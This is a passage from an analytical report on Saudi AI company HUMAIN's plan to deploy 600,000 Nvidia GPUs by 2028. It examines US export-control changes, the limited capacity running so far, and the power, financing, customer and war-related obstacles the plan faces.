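G42 and HUMAIN received the same allowance in November 2025, but by the following summer G42 no longer needed one. On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes NATO countries and other US allies. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted buyers on an approved list. According to Freifeld, the list includes G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The UAE's government agencies are also exempt.

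Saudi Arabia had no such arrangement, and BIS still listed it in Country Groups D:3 and D:4 in August. As a result, two of HUMAIN's main partners can install Nvidia's best GPUs in Abu Dhabi without a licence but need one in Riyadh. The American rules make the UAE easier for Amin's customers, despite the accommodating Saudi regulation he advertises.

The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the UAE terms to be the template if the United States offers comparable treatment to other Gulf countries (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). BIS justified the UAE's upgrade partly by the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, which only India then shared, and by its role in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. Saudi Arabia would need its own justification for similar terms.

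The exemption for Emirati government agencies does not cover state-owned companies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). If BIS applied the same terms to Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN, which is owned by PIF and Aramco, would need approval by name. G42 and Core42 have that approval, but to keep it they must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Morgan Lewis pointed out that BIS did not define the phrase. On any ordinary meaning, HUMAIN would find it hard to meet that condition while the Saudi state controls the company.

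### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, US export controls allowed a company headquartered in China to rent advanced AI chips in someone else's data centre, even though it needed a licence to receive those chips anywhere in the world. BIS confirmed the licence requirement in May 2026 guidance, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If HUMAIN's approval barred Chinese customers before November 2026, it did so through unpublished conditions.

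The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026, exactly a year after HUMAIN's approval. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country in group D:5. That group covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Saudi Arabia is not in D:5, so the rule restricts whom HUMAIN can serve without a licence but does not make HUMAIN itself a restricted customer.

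The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to 200 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at 60,000 TPP each, or 100 superchips. That many GPUs would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks and make up about 0.6% of HUMAIN's allowance if a GB300 counts as one GPU. BIS adds together data centres that operate as a linked network, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. The requirement also applies to a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

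HUMAIN can therefore still do limited business with Chinese companies without a licence, but it would need one to rent them a cluster for training a leading model. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and it exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Operators must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. That could be a lot of work for HUMAIN, because its inference hub with Groq serves many countries.

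The same rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempted companies with US headquarters if exporters meet reporting conditions. The exemption doesn't extend to Saudi Arabia, so AWS can send GPUs to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports it, but still needs one to send them to Riyadh.

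## Power, money, customers and war: the plan's feasibility and progress in 2026

A year after announcing the plan, HUMAIN has reported very few Nvidia GPUs in operation. Its Nvidia-based cloud service had 1.1 megawatts of capacity in September 2026 (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*). That is enough for about 470 GPUs, or less than 0.1% of 600,000.

### What HUMAIN has running

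The first Nvidia chips arrived in late 2025. Amin announced the shipment on LinkedIn and wanted everything running before the new year, according to MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Receives Latest NVIDIA AI Chips to Power National AI Ambitions*. The article doesn't give the number of chips.

HUMAIN had expected to be much further along by now. In 2025 it aimed to build 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam, open both sites in early 2026, and start with 18,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. There is still no public sign that the 18,000-GPU cluster is running. The cloud service uses a different product, the HGX B300, which puts eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs in one server. HUMAIN may be running other Nvidia chips that it hasn't publicised, so 470 is a minimum.

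Some of HUMAIN's progress has been with other chipmakers and doesn't count towards the Nvidia plan. AMD says its MI355X GPUs are live at HUMAIN, and TelecomTV reports that Adobe is moving some of its regional AI work onto HUMAIN's Qualcomm chips.

### Construction, contracts and tenders

HUMAIN and DataVolt are building 100 megawatts at Oxagon for 2028, as part of a 360-megawatt phase. When DataVolt signed its original agreement with Neom in February 2025, the full 1.5 gigawatts was due by 2028, according to MEED.

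The largest building contract is with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology contractor. HUMAIN expanded it from 50 to 250 megawatts, for more than $2.3 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). In October 2026 HUMAIN also invited bids to build Al-Saad, a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion.

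A much bigger project is at an earlier stage. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that HUMAIN has brought in a contractor for a 6-gigawatt campus on an "early contractor involvement" basis. Contractors hired this way usually help with planning before the design is final, so the award doesn't mean anyone has committed to build 6 gigawatts.

| Stage | Project | Capacity | Expected date |
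|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | HUMAIN's cloud on Nvidia GPUs | 1.1 MW | running in September 2026 |
| Under construction | Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | 2028 |
| Contracted | Sites with Al Moammar | 250 MW | not known |
| Out to tender | Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, optionally 200 MW | not known |
| Announced | More Nvidia GPUs | up to 84 MW | late 2026 to August 2027 |
| Announced | More AMD GPUs | up to 250 MW | from the second half of 2027 |
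| Announced | Data centre with Together AI | 250 MW | not known |

These figures can't be added together because some rows list buildings and others list chips that will need buildings. Al-Saad, for example, could house some of the new AMD or Nvidia GPUs.

### The October 2026 expansion

On 22 October 2026 HUMAIN announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, which it put at about 27,000 GPUs. According to EconoTimes, drawing on The National's reporting, HUMAIN would start in the last quarter of 2026 with 14 megawatts of HGX B300 systems, or about 6,000 GPUs. It would add 70 megawatts in 2027, with about 21,000 GPUs from Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. An unnamed US customer would get 50 of those megawatts, with a target of June 2027, and HUMAIN's cloud would get the other 20 in July or August. Both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements.

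Probably only the 50 megawatts for the US customer were new, which is less than the announcement suggested. In September, HUMAIN had already said that it would expand its cloud from 1.1 to 35.1 megawatts by 2027. The October plan gives the cloud 14 megawatts and then 20, which add up to exactly that increase.

HUMAIN didn't say whether the 27,000 GPUs count towards the 600,000. They probably do, because HUMAIN would deploy them within the plan's three years, and the November 2025 announcement covered all Nvidia GPUs it would deploy in that period without listing individual deployments. They would make up 4.5% of the total.

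Even if HUMAIN completes the October expansion on time and also gets the original 18,000 GPUs running, it will have only about 45,000 by the end of August 2027. It would then have less than 15 months to install the other 555,000, or about 37,000 a month, which is more than the entire October expansion.

### Power

The October plan averages about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, so 600,000 GPUs would need almost 1.9 gigawatts. It allows 2.3 kilowatts per GPU in the Blackwell phase and 3.3 in the Vera Rubin phase, so the total would be 1.4 gigawatts with only the older Blackwell chips and 2 gigawatts with only the newer Vera Rubin chips. The higher figure is more realistic because HUMAIN would have to buy most of the GPUs after 2027.

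*Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reported in September that HUMAIN's 2030 target for all its Saudi data centres was also 1.9 gigawatts. By the time Aramco bought its stake in November, the target was 3 gigawatts, according to Abdel Azim. Aramco is contributing computing assets, which may explain a little of the increase. Hancock puts the 2034 target at over 6 gigawatts, and Middle East AI News puts it at 6.6.

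Nvidia's GPUs would use only part of this capacity. HUMAIN's joint venture with AMD and Cisco aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, and Qualcomm's 2025 agreement was for 200 megawatts. If both reached full size, the old target would leave 700 megawatts for Nvidia, enough for about 225,000 GPUs, while the new 3-gigawatt target would leave 1.8 gigawatts, enough for about 580,000. The new target could therefore accommodate nearly the whole Nvidia plan, but two years later than planned.

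All these targets are far above the 467 megawatts that Hancock gives for all Saudi data centres in the first quarter of 2026. Al-Kinani (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*, gives the same figure for early 2023. Hancock's date is more likely, because Hancock names a specific quarter and Al-Kinani's article otherwise uses the figure to describe the kingdom's present position. If the earlier date were right, the country would have more capacity by now and HUMAIN's task would be slightly easier.

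Building in the United States would reduce the load on the Saudi grid. But if half of the 600,000 GPUs went there, the half in Saudi Arabia would still need about 930 megawatts, twice the capacity of all the kingdom's data centres.

#### Substations, storage and cooling

A country with enough power stations can still be unable to supply a large data centre, because the electricity has to reach the site through high-voltage lines and a substation that lowers the voltage. Such lines and substations take years to plan and build. Al-Kinani lists grid connections, substations and large-scale battery storage among the main obstacles to Saudi AI campuses. Batteries can cover short interruptions and smooth sudden swings in demand when thousands of GPUs start or stop work together.

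Cooling adds to the load, especially in the Saudi summer. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, a site's total electricity divided by what its computers use. The National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender known as Infra, asks the data centres it finances to aim for 1.4 or lower. At 1.4, a site with 100 megawatts of IT load draws 140 megawatts from the grid. If HUMAIN's 84 megawatts is IT load, the full 600,000 GPUs would draw about 2.6 gigawatts. Al-Kinani reports that Saudi Arabia may need another 2.5 to 5 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030 for all its data centres.

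HUMAIN has said that the Saudi grid can already deliver the power, so the company doesn't need its own substations. That may be true of the first sites, but evidently not at larger scale. In November 2026 HUMAIN agreed to borrow up to $373 million from Infra for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, enough for up to 1 gigawatt of IT load. A full gigawatt would cover about half of the Nvidia plan, if none of it went to other chipmakers' hardware.

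HUMAIN also says it holds more than 200 plots of land suitable for data centres. This lets it choose the sites easiest to connect, though each still needs its own connection and cooling.

### Money

HUMAIN has not published a budget for the 600,000 GPUs, but its other deals allow a rough estimate. In November 2026, Infra also agreed to lend it up to $293 million for GPUs with about 25 megawatts of IT load, according to Nexithon Technologies. That is $11.7 million per megawatt, or about $36,500 per GPU at the October ratio of GPUs to megawatts. The buildings would cost $10 million per megawatt going by the Al-Saad tender, or about $9.4 million going by the Al Moammar contract, if its price covers all 250 megawatts. HUMAIN's 2025 agreement with AMD works out to $20 million per megawatt.

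| Basis | Cost per MW | Cost of 600,000 GPUs at 1.87 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Infra's loan (GPUs) | $11.7 million | $22 billion |
| Al-Saad tender (buildings) | $10 million | $19 billion |
| Loan and tender together | $21.7 million | $41 billion |
| AMD agreement | $20 million | $37 billion |

The figures in the last two rows are close, which suggests that the AMD price includes buildings as well as chips. If so, the Nvidia plan would cost around $40 billion. The chips alone would cost at least $22 billion, and probably more, since lenders rarely finance the whole price of equipment. Customers who buy their own GPUs could pay part of the cost.

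The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia's entire AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt. Hancock reports that the estimate assumes only about half of the announced capacity gets built. HUMAIN's Nvidia plan alone would cost almost as much, though some of the GPUs would be in the United States.

#### Where the money could come from

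PIF has about $900 billion in assets, but it can spare less for HUMAIN than that total suggests. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF had been explicit that its companies must "reduce their draw on the sovereign". HUMAIN has therefore been looking for money elsewhere.

Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash is the largest sum so far. The two Infra loans total $667 million. They grew out of a non-binding January framework for up to $1.2 billion to support 250 megawatts of data centres, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). HUMAIN and Infra have not disclosed the loans' interest rate or length, or how much HUMAIN has drawn.

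HUMAIN also wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data-centre fund. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that the money would help finance the 250 megawatts with Al Moammar, which could eventually grow to 1 gigawatt.

Aramco's cash, the loans and the fund come to $5.8 billion, about 14% of $41 billion. Alvarez & Marsal expects debt to cover roughly three-quarters of the Saudi expansion. With the same share of debt, the $5.1 billion from Aramco and the fund could support about $21 billion of projects, or half of the Nvidia plan. But HUMAIN hasn't raised the fund yet, and it will also need Aramco's money for AMD's chips, its own AI models and the rest of the business.

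A stock market listing would come too late to help. Amin wants to list HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and the three-year plan ends in November 2028. Davis also sees a difficulty in asking the public to invest before the company has done most of its spending.

Outside investors might also help HUMAIN get chips. Soliman told Hancock that bringing them in would prepare the company for an arrangement with Washington like G42's, which gives easier access to Nvidia's best GPUs. This is plausible for American investors, but more money from Aramco seems unlikely to have the same effect.

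### Customers

HUMAIN's main evidence of demand is that its Nvidia cloud is more than 90% full. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce, for instance, uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. But the cloud has only 1.1 megawatts of capacity. A few government bodies could easily fill the roughly 1 megawatt in use, so the figure is very weak evidence that anyone will rent a thousand times as much. Middle East AI News, however, took the 90% figure as confirmation that demand exceeds supply.

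The larger deals are better evidence, though few are firm. Ismail's outlet, Sharikat Mubasher, reported on 31 August 2026 that HUMAIN would build a 250-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Together AI, an American company that rents out GPUs and runs open models for developers. Nebius has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, the unnamed US customer would take another 50, and AWS plans up to 50 by 2028. If all four deals go ahead in full, they will use 400 megawatts, or 13% of HUMAIN's 2030 target. xAI could add 500 megawatts, but its data centre still has no location.

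#### Who pays for empty data centres

Who bears the risk of weak demand depends on what these customers have promised. A tenant that signs a "take-or-pay" contract must pay for its capacity even if it doesn't use it, so the tenant bears most of the risk. Without such contracts, the owner bears it. It isn't clear which kind of deal HUMAIN has with Together AI. The two companies said they would build the data centre together, which might make Together AI a co-investor, a tenant or both. Together AI also has to find customers of its own, so even a long lease would be safe only if Together AI could keep paying.

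The Saudi state seems to bear most of the risk for now, because it controls both of HUMAIN's shareholders and the lender, Infra. Nexithon Technologies points out that Infra will be left with idle grid capacity if tenants arrive more slowly than expected. As a safeguard for Infra, customers must have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity, or be in advanced negotiations for it, before the financing closes. This is a fairly weak test, because negotiations can fail after HUMAIN has borrowed the money.

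Unused grid connections would cost HUMAIN far less than unused GPUs. At the loan's rate of $373 million per gigawatt, 500 megawatts of unused connections would cost about $187 million. GPUs for the same capacity would cost nearly $6 billion and lose value quickly as newer chips came out. It therefore makes sense for HUMAIN to build connections first and order GPUs only once it has customers, though this would make the November 2028 date even harder to meet.

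HUMAIN can also fill its data centres by training and running its own ALLaM models, though this brings in no outside revenue unless people pay for the models. Its planned venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, which Amin said could launch by the end of 2026, could bring in more computing work. The fund would invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi Arabia or to employ people there. Soliman described it as industrial policy in the form of a venture fund.

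The fund may well attract customers. But when a start-up spends HUMAIN's investment on renting HUMAIN's GPUs, the money returns to HUMAIN, and the rent is little evidence of whether the price is competitive. Ten billion dollars would also pay for about a quarter of the Nvidia plan, so it seems odd to put that much into start-ups while looking for outside money to build data centres.

### War

The US-Iran war has given foreign customers a new reason to hesitate. In early March 2026, drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Hancock reports that these were the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centres. AWS had to move customers' work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage.

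HUMAIN would find it harder than AWS to recover from such an attack, because its main sites are all in Saudi Arabia, while AWS could move work to its data centres in other countries. Dammam looks the most exposed, since it is on the Gulf coast facing Iran, whereas Oxagon is across the country on the Red Sea. Customers who need an uninterrupted service would probably want spare capacity abroad, and paying for it would reduce their savings from cheap Saudi electricity. Companies training models may worry less, since they can save their progress and resume at another site if enough GPUs are available there. HUMAIN's planned US campus could serve as a backup for both groups if it is built.

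Investors face the same danger, and insurers may charge more to cover buildings full of expensive chips. Hancock writes that it is unclear how much the war and export controls will deter foreign investment. The deals with Together AI and Nebius came after the March strikes, which suggests that the war has not deterred everyone, though neither company is known to have put much money at risk yet.

HUMAIN told Bloomberg around the start of September that it was still on track to meet its 2030 and 2034 capacity targets despite the war. The company can still meet those dates if it builds much faster later in the decade, so its claim is hard to disprove now. In that statement, HUMAIN did not say whether it still expects to deploy 600,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2028.
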